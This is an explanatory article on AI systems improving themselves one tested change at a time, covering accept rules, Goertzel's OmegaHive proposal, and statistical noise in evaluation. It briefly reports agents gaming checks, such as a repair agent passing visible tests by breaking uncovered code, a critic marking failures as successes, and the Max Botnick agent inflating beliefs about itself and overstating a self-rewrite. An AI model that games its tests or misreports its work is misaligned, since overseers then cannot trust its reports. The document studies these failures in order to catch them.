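# Stepwise self-improvement of AI systems by testing one change at a time

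## What is stepwise self-improvement?

Stepwise self-improvement is a method of making an AI system better by repeated trial. A program measures how well the current version of the system performs, makes one change, tests the changed version, and keeps the change if the result is good enough. It then starts again from whichever version it kept. Engineers have always worked roughly like this, but software now does most of the work, including coming up with the changes.

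In 1966, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design better machines. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces attempts at self-improvement since then. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, generated and tested its own problem-solving rules, but it relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove bad rules by hand. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would be useful. Most early systems also had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where useful changes are hard to find. Language models eased that problem because they can read a program and a log of its failures and produce an edit that at least makes sense.

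Most interest in self-improving AI is very recent. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched the preprint server arXiv for papers that mention "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for when a system's improvements help it produce further ones. They found 173 papers up to mid-October 2026, 153 of them from that year. Also in 2026, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building a general intelligence one cognitive mechanism at a time.

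### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical agent repairs software bugs. It uses a language model, the *base model*, whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. The *harness* is the surrounding prompts, tools, memory and control code that let this text predictor open files and run programs. The current version of the agent, the *baseline*, repairs 52 of the 100 bugs in the test.

A second language model serves as the *proposer*. It finds a common failure in the logs, which is that the agent submits a repair without first running the project's own tests. It writes a few lines of control code that make the agent run them. The agent with those lines added is a *candidate*. The *evaluator*, which here consists of the 100 bugs and the scoring code, gives the candidate a score of 57. This example uses a simple *accept rule*, under which a candidate replaces the baseline if it repairs more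 bugs. This candidate does, so the next one must score higher than 57 to be accepted.

Next, the proposer suggests a longer prompt that lists common mistakes. This candidate scores 55, and the loop discards it, even though it scores higher than the original version. The third proposal, a file where the agent keeps notes on earlier repairs, scores 60, so the loop keeps it. After three rounds, the agent has two new features and repairs eight more bugs than it did at the start.

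Real loops vary in all of these parts. The accept rule may require a minimum margin or a repeat of the test. Some loops also keep their weaker versions in an *archive* from which the search can branch again, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) splits a round into generating candidates, selecting among them and committing the chosen one, and does not assume that a committed change helps. That caution is sensible because the loop has only scores, so a *false commit*, an accepted change that does not improve true performance, looks the same in its records as a real improvement.

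"Better" therefore always means better according to some evaluator. If the evaluator in the example had timed the agent instead of counting repairs, the habit of running the tests first would probably have scored worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes this dependence on an evaluator in its definition of self-improvement, and attributes to it every type of failure it describes in self-evaluating systems.

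### What the loop can change

Ren and colleagues, whose survey appeared in July 2026, offer a notation that helps to keep the possible changes apart. They write the agent at step t as

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

where θ stands for the weights of the base model and Σ for the harness, which they call the scaffold. The harness in turn has four components, Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ): prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In the bug-repair example, running the tests first was a change to g and the file of notes was a change to m. An update operator, U, turns what the agent's own runs produce (scores, critiques, proposed edits) into the next version, Aₜ₊₁. U can also draw on the earlier versions, so a loop can go back to one of them when a change turns out badly.

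Self-improvement requires a lasting change to θ or Σ. While the agent works on a task, it also carries temporary state, such as a half-finished plan, which it normally drops when the task ends. An agent that corrects an error in its answer without changing θ or Σ has not improved itself.

A change to the *harness* alters Σ but not θ. Such changes are popular largely because they are quick to make and easy to undo, and the loop can test them immediately by running the agent.

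A change to the *weights* alters θ. It requires a training run, costs far more, and affects everything the model does. It also fits the idea of "one change" less well, because training adjusts a great many weights together and nobody checks whether any single adjustment helped. A stepwise loop therefore accepts or rejects the training run as a whole.

The *architecture* is the layout of the neural network, meaning how many layers it has, what each one computes, and how they connect. The notation has no symbol for it because θ stands for the weights of a network whose layout is already fixed. A new layout usually needs new weights, and testing it fairly then requires training a network with that layout and comparing it with one that has the old layout.

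*Training code* is the program that sets the weights, including choices such as the data and learning rate. It belongs to the part of U that updates θ. Editing it does not change the agent directly. An edit affects only models that are later trained with the code, and the agent's own model may not be one of them.

Most systems change one of these and hold the rest fixed. An exception is *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), which changes both the harness and the weights. In one test, the system has to choose the right charge out of 191 from the facts of a Chinese criminal case. The first version scored 13.5%. Harness changes raised the score to 50.0%, mainly by handing the work to a conventional text classifier and tuning it, and then progress stalled. Weight updates raised it further to 70.1%. Some of that 20-point gain may reflect a fit to the test cases, because the reward for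 the weight updates came from running the agent's programs on the same cases used for the reported result.

### Three things called self-improvement

The same loop can serve quite different ends, and people use one name for all of them.

An AI system may be improving something other than itself. In autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent runs experiments on the training of a small model. Hebbar and colleagues classify autoresearch as editing neither its own harness nor its own weights. The small model may get much better, but the agent suggesting the experiments stays the same. Among the papers that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined in full, 90 described their own loops as recursive self-improvement. In 52 of these, the loop changed part of the system that ran it, in 25 it changed a component that the system later used, and in 13 it improved a separate target.

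The system may instead be improving *its own performance on tasks*. The bug-repair agent did this, but its loop could have run for a year without producing better proposals, because they came from a separate model that no accepted change altered. When an agent proposes its own changes, getting better at the task may also make it better at modifying itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this overlap, since solving its test problems and editing its own code are both programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a special case. If the task were writing poetry, an agent that became a better poet would not necessarily be better at rewriting its own code.

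The remaining possibility is that the system improves its ability to make further improvements, which is the only case where the process is recursive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines this case by whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is made. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's older definition, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, is slightly stricter because it requires the change to expand the system's capacity to improve, not just raise its performance. The stricter definition seems better, since a loop can easily rewrite its own proposer and make it worse. STOP, a 2024 program that is given its own improvement code to improve, got better from round to round with GPT-4 as its base model, but *Dalek* (2026) notes that it got worse with weaker models.

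It is hard to tell from the size of the gains whether a proposer has improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example in which two versions of a system, A and B, both score zero, but B is easier to improve, so any proposer would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early proposer works on A and a later one works on B, the later gain is eight times as large, even though the change of proposer had no effect.

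The remedy is to give the earlier and later proposers the same starting system and budget and compare what they produce. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a test like this, though on only one system and under one budget. Starting from identical copies of that system, the original improvement procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. Such tests are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that only four of the 26 papers in the audit that claimed a better improver ran this comparison with matched budgets. Three of the four tests favoured the later improver, and the fourth, in STOP, had mixed results.

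*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, draws a finer distinction between an improver that has become better at revising how a robot learns and one that has become better at revising itself. Most of the argument about runaway progress concerns the second kind.

The "self" in self-improvement can refer to the model alone or to the wider system around it. Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind notes a similar ambiguity in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026): people who say a model knows something sometimes mean the trained weights and sometimes the whole workflow around them. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes loops that rewrite prompts and tools as improving an external artefact while the model stays frozen. Ren and colleagues consider the harness half of the agent, so an agent that rewrites its harness is improving itself. The wider definition is more useful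 for stepwise loops because many of them never change the weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" only to describe the structure of the process, which refers back to itself, and the word doesn't imply a self in any deeper sense.

The other word, "closed", describes human supervision. Chen, Wang and Qu call a loop closed when the system validates and applies its own changes without human review. They contrast this with loops in which a person checks every change, and with loops in which the signal is automatic but people audit the outcomes. A closed loop may never change its proposer, and a laboratory can improve its proposer while a person approves each step.

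### Gains that add up and gains that accelerate

People use "compound" to mean either that improvements accumulate or that they accelerate. Suppose an agent repairs 50 bugs out of 100 and then gains three in every round, reaching 53, 56 and 59. Its improvements accumulate because each round starts from the previous result. If another agent gains two, then three, then four and a half on average, its improvements also accelerate, because each gain is 50% larger than the last.

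Zhang and colleagues report that improvements from one setting can "compound" with continued self-improvement in another, but they also state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. These statements are consistent if "compound" means only that gains accumulate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this weaker sense "accumulation" and reserve "compounding" for improver gains that themselves grow over time.

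Scores don't distinguish the two well, partly because they have a maximum. An agent that repairs 95 bugs out of 100 can repair at most five more, however good its proposer has become. Sunehag measures work instead. He uses the term *cumulative deepening* for gains that build on earlier products. Later achievements lie further and further from the starting point, but each takes less work than it otherwise would because of what the system has kept from earlier stages. He illustrates this with a deliberately simple task, finding whether the number of 1s in a string of binary digits is odd or even as the string grows by one digit at a time. Starting afresh takes n + 1 steps for a string of n digits, or 101 steps at the hundredth digit, while a system that has kept its previous answer and its place in the string needs only two steps each time.

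The second digit also took two steps. The saving over a fresh start keeps growing, but the next stage never takes less work. For acceleration, Sunehag instead requires *recursive gain*. This occurs when a system contributes to building a new one that is more efficient at improving, so that the next step of similar size takes the new system less effort than it would have taken the old one, or the same resources bring a bigger step. His criterion for recursive self-improvement is that this gain continues from generation to generation.

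Even a better improver may not give lasting acceleration. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, the version with the updated procedure gained about 50% more per round than the version without it, but it still levelled off, though later and at a higher level. Conversely, Sunehag notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each comparable improvement takes more work, provided that the people and machines doing the work multiply fast enough. For example, a laboratory that doubles its computing power every few months may progress rapidly even if its loop is getting no more efficient.

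### What decides whether the loop works

The loop may mistake noise for an improvement. In the bug-repair example, the first accepted change raised the score from 52 to 57. If the 100 bugs are a random sample of those the agent will meet, a score near 52 has a standard error of about five points, so the accepted gain was no larger than the sampling error in a single score.

A loop that tests each change only once can miss good designs, because a change that fails in one round might help in a later one. The longer prompt didn't improve the agent's results when the loop tested it, but it might have done so a round later, once the agent had its file of notes.

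Do the gains hold up on other tasks and with a newer base model, or do they appear only on the test used to select them? And do they accelerate? *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) addresses the second question with a model in which more capable AI makes research more productive, but further advances become harder to find. The model also includes a delay between each improvement and its effect on later research.

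## How would a system be built up one cognitive mechanism at a time?

The bug-repair agent gained small features, such as a file of notes. In August 2026, Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* proposed running the same kind of loop with much larger pieces, such as a new way of reasoning or directing attention. He hopes that a system that keeps adding such pieces and testing each one could eventually reach human-level general intelligence.

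The proposal grew out of AGI-26, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in San Francisco. Many of the people Goertzel met there were giving groups of coding agents research papers, some of them his, and telling the agents to turn them all into one working AGI. He sees promise in this but doubts that the whole system can be built at once. A component that does well in a small test usually needs a lot of adjustment before it works at full scale. Someone has to change its algorithm, how it represents knowledge, or how it exchanges data with other components. When a system has only one new component, a new failure probably has something to do with that component, but with thirty unfinished components, the fault could lie in any of them, and each repair may disrupt the others.

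### OmegaClaw and OmegaHive

OmegaClaw is a program that runs a language model in a continuous loop and connects it to AtomSpace, a knowledge graph (a store of facts and the links between them) from Goertzel's long-running Hyperon project. The language model is the base model and everything around it is the harness, which is unusually elaborate because it includes software that reasons over the graph. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as a rebuild of the agent program OpenClaw in a programming language suited to programs that modify themselves. The code is public, and Fetch.ai's guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* explains how to download, change and run it.

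An OmegaHive is a group of these agents working together. Many of the mechanisms it would try come from PRIMUS, Goertzel's design for a mind with many different parts, including probabilistic logic, evolutionary program learning and several kinds of memory. Each mechanism goes in a *Module Space*, a slot with a fixed interface, so the hive can call a neural network, a theorem prover or a hand-written planner in much the same way. The hive stores the state of a task, including its goals, plans and remaining budget, in a separate record called a *Context Frame* rather than in the language model's context window. A developer can therefore replace one module without retraining the whole system.

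### From baseline to verdict

A round starts with the baseline hive's results on the full set of tests. The hive takes one mechanism from a paper, works out the details, writes the code and connects it. It also looks through other teams' versions of OmegaHive for anything it could borrow. It then compares the version with the new mechanism to the baseline under matched conditions, and tunes the mechanism until it is good enough or stops improving. Finally, the hive promotes the mechanism into the next baseline, parks it or rejects it. Parking presumably means keeping the code for a later attempt, since Goertzel expects some teams to return to a mechanism once the components around it have matured.

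The bug-repair loop judged each proposal without tuning it first. That is risky with a complicated mechanism because a poor setting can make a good idea look bad. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tested an agent that looks up records of its earlier attempts, and found that retrieving up to five records worked better than retrieving one or ten on both of its benchmarks. A loop that tried only ten would have underestimated how well the memory could work. Matched conditions should also include equal tuning, since a candidate tuned for twenty rounds has an unfair advantage over an untuned baseline.

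A new mechanism can first run in *shadow mode*, alongside the module it might replace, and take control only after measurements support it. For example, a new planner could suggest a route at every junction while the hive keeps following the old planner. This is an easy way to catch a planner that suggests walking into walls, but it can't fully show how good the new routes are because the hive doesn't follow them.

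Different teams may add mechanisms in different orders and end up with different systems. Goertzel welcomes this because teams working in parallel can try more designs and later borrow from each other's systems. He accepts that some benefits may appear only once many mechanisms work together, but he expects any good mechanism to improve at least some measurements when it is added.

### A profile instead of a score

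Goertzel does not want a single AGI score, partly because developers tend to optimise whatever benchmark they have. A single score can also hide what a change did. Suppose a hive gains a mechanism for slow, careful reasoning, and gets better at hard problems but worse at tasks that need a quick reaction. The two effects could cancel out in an average, and the loop would discard a useful mechanism. With separate scores, a developer can see both effects and add a control that turns the slow reasoning off when speed matters.

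Goertzel's proposed profile covers breadth, learning, transfer to new tasks, calibration (whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy), work with other agents, ease of governance, cost and speed. The weakest areas count for at least as much as the average. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* also divides intelligence into separate abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes held-out tests for them. But it compares AI systems with people, while Goertzel mainly wants to compare a hive with its own previous version.

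A profile makes the accept rule harder to write. If a candidate gets better at mathematics and slightly worse at cooperating, someone has to decide how much loss in cooperation is acceptable for that gain in mathematics. Goertzel offers priorities for such decisions and leaves difficult cases to people.

His test suite has ten environments. The hive navigates a maze in AGI Maze, works on software in RepoOps, and writes mathematical proofs in LeanGarden that a separate program checks. Others cover robots, scientific research, social interaction and the hive's management of its own permissions, and one tests whether skills carry over between environments. In every environment, the hive can record what it expects to happen before an important action, including the cost, time and risk, and the environment then returns an authenticated record of what did happen. A hive that expects a repair to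 take two minutes but needs forty would do badly on self-knowledge even if the repair worked.

Two kinds of trial can compare a candidate with the baseline. A *frozen-state trial* tests whether the candidate makes better decisions immediately. A *developmental trial* starts both from the same snapshot, gives them the same series of experiences, and measures how fast they learn and how much they forget. A new memory system needs a developmental trial because it starts with nothing stored. When several mechanisms are under study, Goertzel would also test them in different combinations.

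The hive can study some of the tasks openly. Promotion depends on fresh, hidden instances with new structure, and a further reserve stays unused until the candidate's code is final. After scoring, much of the record of the hive's work, including failed plans and successful proofs, can be added to its study material. Because the suite is used for learning as well as testing, it needs a steady supply of new hidden tasks.

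### Checking the tests

Goertzel says he tried to come up with simple, elegant tests and failed. The ten environments are a large, untidy collection that he assembled with help from language models, and any of them might be too easy, impossible or passable by a shortcut. He proposes checking each test by trying it on agents whose strengths and weaknesses the designers already understand.

| Agent | What its result shows |
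|---|---|
| Random, greedy or do-nothing agent | How often an agent succeeds by accident |
| Hand-written specialist | What ordinary narrow engineering can achieve |
| Trained specialist | Whether the task rewards learning |
| Strong solver with the same information as the hive | The best score the hive could realistically reach |
| Solver that can see the hidden state | Whether the task is possible at all |
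| Deliberately bad agent | Whether the scoring puts bad behaviour where it belongs |

The designers tune the specialists on public tasks, freeze them, and then generate new tasks of varying difficulty. On a good test, the trivial agents score low, the specialists differ clearly from one another, and the strong solvers reliably do well.

*What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026) reports a check of this kind on 53 tasks. Its agent solved three tasks without memory and all 53 with full information, so nearly all of them require memory and none is impossible. The test can also distinguish between memory designs. Success averaged 39% when the agent stored no descriptions of what its camera saw, 56% to 60% when it stored written descriptions, and 70% when it stored the camera frames.

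Designers also benefit from knowing which ability a test measures. If an agent gets lost in the maze, it may have a bad map or it may plan badly with a good one. Goertzel suggests giving it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, the map was the problem. If it still gets lost, the designers can restore its own map and give it a perfect planner.

Further checks test whether the agent is taking shortcuts. Rewording a problem shouldn't change the agent's answer, and suspiciously good results on problems whose answers are on the internet suggest that the agent is recalling them. One of the bad agents is a hive that sends ten times as many messages to produce the same result, and it should score worse. Another is a repair agent that passes the visible tests by breaking something they don't cover, and it should fail. The scoring should also reward a scientific agent for correctly saying that the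 data are insufficient to distinguish between two explanations.

The weak point is that the hives would build most of this themselves, with human advice. A hive that overlooks a kind of mistake when writing a mechanism may overlook it again when writing the test. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example from EvoSkill-GUI, an agent that operates phones and computers and writes its own skills. Its critic runs on the same base model as the agent. In an audit of 143 failures, the critic made errors on 28 and marked at least four as successes.

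An anecdote from OmegaClaw's history gives another reason to have outsiders write at least some of the hidden tests. Goertzel recounts that Max Botnick, the first OmegaClaw agent, examined seven of its beliefs about itself and missed that some were inflated until a colleague challenged them. The agent's account is inconsistent, since it wrote in one message that five of the seven were inflated and in another that the colleague caught two.

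### Why the cycle might reinforce itself

Goertzel thinks each round could make the next one easier. A hive with better planning, memory and coding should be better at reading the next paper, implementing its mechanism and diagnosing failures. It can also reuse the procedures, proofs and records of failure from earlier tests. Fixed interfaces keep a good module useful when the modules around it change, and let teams import modules from one another. People can answer questions when the hive gets stuck instead of working on build scripts and routine debugging.

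Fixed interfaces help gains accumulate, but they don't by themselves make the next gain larger. Better implementation is what would make the process recursive, and a matched comparison of an early hive with a later one could test whether it does.

Goertzel calls this a "positive-feedback hypothesis" and says nobody has yet demonstrated it. The loop could stall, coding agents could remain too unreliable, or the PRIMUS mechanisms might not work well together. Evaluation might require too many resources or be too easy to game, and the hives might keep needing a lot of human help. He argues that the method is still worth trying because it would let researchers measure each of these problems, and because even a failed mechanism leaves a record that another team can use.

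People would stay in the loop, deciding what kind of mind to build, which values and limits on authority to protect, and which risks to accept. They could reject a change that raises the scores but is ethically troubling, or keep a powerful one in shadow mode. Goertzel expects people to intervene less often as the hives improve, but wants their interventions to remain decisive.

His standards for progress are strict. The weakest abilities should improve along with the strong ones, and the gains should hold up on fresh hidden tasks. The hive should learn faster without losing old skills, while using less computing and human time. Comparisons with and without the mechanism should show that it caused the gain, and the limits on permissions and the ability to undo changes should remain in place. He would not accept a single impressive demonstration, or a gain that disappears when the test is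 repeated with a different random seed.

So far there are no results to judge by these standards. Goertzel says his team is building the loop and trying preliminary versions, and his post summarises three design papers, on the loop, the test suite and the checks on the tests. No results from the loop appear to have come out since August 2026. The story of the agent Max Botnick does not provide them either. In the subtitle of his post about it, Goertzel says the agent reprogrammed itself, but when he asked a few days later, the agent replied that it had built new checks on its beliefs and that they were not yet running in its continuous loop.

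### What happens when tested agents gain a module

The closest tested work uses ordinary language-model agents with replaceable parts. AgentSquare (2024) divides an agent into planning, reasoning, tool use and memory modules, and searches for a combination that does well on a given task. Its modules are much simpler than the mechanisms Goertzel has in mind, and its goal of a good score on one task is much narrower than his profile.

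Several newer systems concentrate on one or two parts of the agent. Agent S4, which Jiang includes in the survey, spends 15 rounds changing its tool interfaces and its knowledge of how to use them while the base model stays frozen. It uses validation scores to choose which versions to build on. *EvolvingBrain* (2026) adds a library of skills to agents that play Minecraft or work in DiscoveryWorld, another simulated world. It compares them with agents that have the same interface and interaction budget but no library. Across three base models, the library raised success by an average of 11.64 percentage points in Minecraft and 8.44 in DiscoveryWorld. This fits Goertzel's expectation that a good module can show a measurable benefit by itself.

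The benefit can depend heavily on the base model. In the same Minecraft tests, a rival skill library, MMSkills, raised the success of Qwen3.8-27B by 12.17 points but added only 0.53 with the stronger Kimi-K3 and 1.32 with GPT-5.6-Sol, also a stronger model. *EvolvingBrain*'s own library still added about ten points with each of those two. A hive that promoted MMSkills because of its results with the weaker model would have had little reason to keep it after upgrading to either stronger one.

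The rest of the harness can also affect a mechanism's results. *SubtleMemory* (2026) found that putting a memory system inside OpenClaw can change its results even when the memory system and the question stay comparable. Outside OpenClaw, the model receives the retrieved memories as a numbered list in its prompt, while inside it, the answering rules become workspace instructions and the memories arrive separately as context. Comparing one memory system inside OpenClaw with another outside it therefore measures the combined effect of changing the memory system and the harness. *ClawArena* (2026) avoids this problem when it tests MetaClaw, which learns skills from earlier failures, by comparing MetaClaw running on top of OpenClaw with OpenClaw alone.

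Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) lists other papers' results on the benchmarks it uses and warns that their base models, judges, task selections, harnesses and budgets differ from its own. Even with everything held fixed, two runs of the same version differed by up to 4.8 points, more than its 2.4-point lead over a rival in one test.

A memory module's gain may also depend on which tasks its memories came from. SIDiffAgent, an image-generating agent in Jiang's survey, raised its score on one benchmark from 0.860 to 0.873 with memories built on a different benchmark. With memories from the same kind of task, it reached 0.901. On these figures, hidden tests that resemble the practice tasks too closely would make a memory module look about three times as useful as it would be elsewhere.

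A memory module is especially easy to credit with gains that came from something else. Suppose an agent fails at a task, writes down what went wrong, and succeeds on its next attempt. The notes may have helped, but the agent also had a second chance. *Hippo* (2026) measured how much extra attempts help an agent with no memory on WebArena, a set of website tasks. Averaged over four sites, the agent succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts, but it solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. A memory system that solved 70% after eight attempts would appear to improve on a single attempt by almost six points, but it would do worse than plain repetition. *Hippo* therefore requires any self-evolving method to beat direct retries with the same feedback and the same definition of success.

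If every attempt at every task had an independent 64.3% chance of success, eight attempts would solve more than 99.9% of the tasks. The agent failed all eight attempts on about 26% of them, so its failures must cluster on particular tasks. More attempts evidently do little for these tasks, but a memory of lessons from other tasks might help.

Retries also have a weakness, because someone or something has to recognise the successful attempt. An agent that fills in a form wrongly seven times and correctly once has not finished the job if it can't tell which version to submit. A fair test gives the agent with memory and the one that only tries again the same feedback and the same total amount of computation, since writing and reading notes uses computation that could have gone to more attempts.

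EvoSkill-GUI has passed a similar test. It can revise its skills up to twice per task, so three plain attempts are a natural comparison. Jiang reports that on the MobileWorld benchmark, the agent with skills did better than three attempts without them and used a similar number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes).

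## How can the system tell whether a change helped?

Suppose a loop tests each version of an agent on 40 pass-or-fail tasks, and the baseline's true success rate is 50%. The baseline's score will vary by chance from one test to the next, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 11 points. A candidate that is truly 2 points better than the baseline therefore wins only about 57% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, and one that is 2 points worse wins about 43%.

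At these odds, a loop that keeps whatever scores higher will often keep changes that make the agent worse. If good and bad proposals of this size are equally common, about 43% of the changes it accepts are bad. If three proposals in four are bad, about 69% are. Adding tasks helps slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. An 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, would require about 9,800 tasks per version.

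Luck can affect the result in two ways. The 40 tasks are only a sample and may happen to suit one version. The agent's behaviour also varies, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeating the same test averages out the agent's randomness, but checking whether the sample favoured one version requires new tasks.

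### Reusing the same tests

A loop may compare versions hundreds of times. Suppose it tries 100 changes that have no effect, so every candidate's true success rate stays at 50%. If the scores are independent, the luckiest candidate should score about 70% on the 40 tasks. The loop would then record a 20-point improvement even though the agent is no better.

Reusing the same 40 tasks is also a problem because earlier results influence later proposals. The loop keeps changes partly because they suit those tasks, and the proposer builds on those changes, often after reading about the agent's failures on the same tasks. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps those that look significant. Two 2015 papers, *The reusable holdout* by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues and *The Ladder* by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, provide the statistical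 background. When results from a dataset guide the choice of what to test on it next, the usual error estimates are no longer valid and false discoveries become more common.

The obvious remedies work poorly in a self-improving loop. A larger test set reduces noise, but the number of comparisons grows as long as the loop runs. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of error among all the tests, so it requires knowing the number of tests in advance. Using new tasks in every round would work, but someone has to keep supplying the tasks and their correct answers.

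Reuse can also halt a loop. Once a mediocre candidate has scored 70% by luck, later candidates have to beat 70%, and one whose true success rate is 55% will almost always fail. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect "lock-in". It may protect the agent from further false commits, but it can also block real improvements.

### Accepting a change by betting on it

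PACE, published in June 2026, is an accept rule designed for this situation. The loop runs the baseline and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores every task that both pass or both fail. A task that only the candidate passes counts as a win, and a task that only the baseline passes counts as a loss. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, a win is no more likely than a loss.

The rule treats these results as a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary stake, E, of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of the current stake, λ, that the next result will be a win:

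E → E × (1 + λ) after a win

E → E × (1 − λ) after a loss

The loop accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated risk of a false commit. If the tasks run out first, the loop keeps the baseline. ZayxShawn uses a bet of 0.5 and an α of 0.05, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. Seven straight wins bring the stake to only 17.1, but an eighth brings it to about 25.6, which is enough. Nine wins and one loss give 19.2, just below the threshold. Eleven wins and two losses give 1.5¹¹ × 0.5², or about 21.6, so the loop accepts the candidate.

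The loop can check the stake after every task without raising the risk of error. If wins and losses are equally likely, the average stake after the next bet is half of 1.5E plus half of 0.5E, which is E again. The game is therefore fair, and a gambler who can't borrow cannot make a fair game profitable on average by choosing when to stop. If useless candidates reached a stake of 20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average. That is impossible, because the starting stake is 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most one in twenty, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the loop instead ran an ordinary significance test after every task and stopped at the first significant result, it would have many opportunities to get one by chance.

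ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). Another language model proposed changes to their prompts. Most tasks were school mathematics problems. The loop reused 40 tasks to make its decisions, and ZayxShawn checked those decisions on a *held-out set* of 120 tasks that the loop did not use to propose or select changes.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. A loop that kept every change that raised the score accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the held-out tasks. With PACE, the loop accepted only the one real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. Both rules raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 57 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain was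 74 points with PACE and 54 with the simple rule, but five runs of each are too few to establish that difference.

Another experiment had no planted improvement, and the agents' answers varied from one attempt to the next. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false commits according to the held-out check. The smallest model ended 4.9 points worse than it began. With PACE, the loop accepted fewer than one change per run on average. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well in both experiments, which suggests that most of the benefit came from requiring strong evidence rather than from the betting scheme.

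These are small experiments with one family of models, and they cover only changes to prompts. The guarantee also applies to each decision, not to the whole run, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept five of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that even the guarantee for each decision assumes a candidate chosen in advance and tasks that the loop has not used before. It no longer holds if the loop picks the best-looking of several candidates before the test or reuses tasks from round to round.

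Because the test is cautious, the loop misses small improvements, some of which might have become useful in combination with later changes. In a single pass over 40 tasks, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is a measured gain of 20 points. Testing on more tasks can reveal smaller gains, but only down to a limit. With a bet of 0.5, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. If they differ on a fifth of all tasks, that requires a true gain of about five points. With a true gain of two points, the stake would usually shrink however long the test continued. A smaller bet could detect that gain, but only after many more tasks. When ZayxShawn weakened the harmful instruction so that removing it would raise the score by about 18 points, the average gain with PACE was 14 points.

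### The Resolution Hypothesis

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, looked for the same problem in other researchers' published methods. They argue that self-improving agents stall because noisy tests cannot identify the good changes, not because the proposer fails to produce any. They define an evaluation's *resolution* as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise.

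Their study covers seven methods, which change the prompts, skills, memories or control code around a frozen base model. They ran these methods 1,030 times in total, with six base models on four benchmarks, and collected over 2.1 million test attempts. Most earlier papers report a single run of each method.

The study separates two sources of variation. Running a method again produces a different result, for example another prompt. Call that result A, and let Y(A) be its true quality, the average score it would receive over endless repetitions of the test. A single observed score, Ŷ, also contains evaluation noise, ε:

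Ŷ = Y(A) + ε

Var(Ŷ) = σ² + τ²

Here σ² is the variance between repeated tests of the same prompt, and τ² is the variance in true quality between prompts from separate runs. Only σ² matters for deciding whether one finished prompt beats the baseline. A comparison of two methods has to allow for both, because another run of either method would have produced a different prompt.

The standard deviation σ was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on three of the benchmarks and reached 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The other component, τ, ranged from zero to 12.3 points. These figures are large compared with the improvements researchers usually report. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results had an error bar, and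 only six were averages over more than one run of the method.

To detect a true difference Δ between two methods, a researcher needs at least this many runs of each:

N ≥ 2 × ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

The two z terms depend on the risks of a false alarm and a missed difference that the researcher will tolerate. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they add up to about 2.80. A single run on Terminal-Bench typically has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so detecting a 3.4-point lead takes 2 × (2.80/3.4)² × 4.1², or about 23 runs per method. The other three benchmarks need 5, 10 and 19 runs per method. With one run per method, a researcher would pick the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

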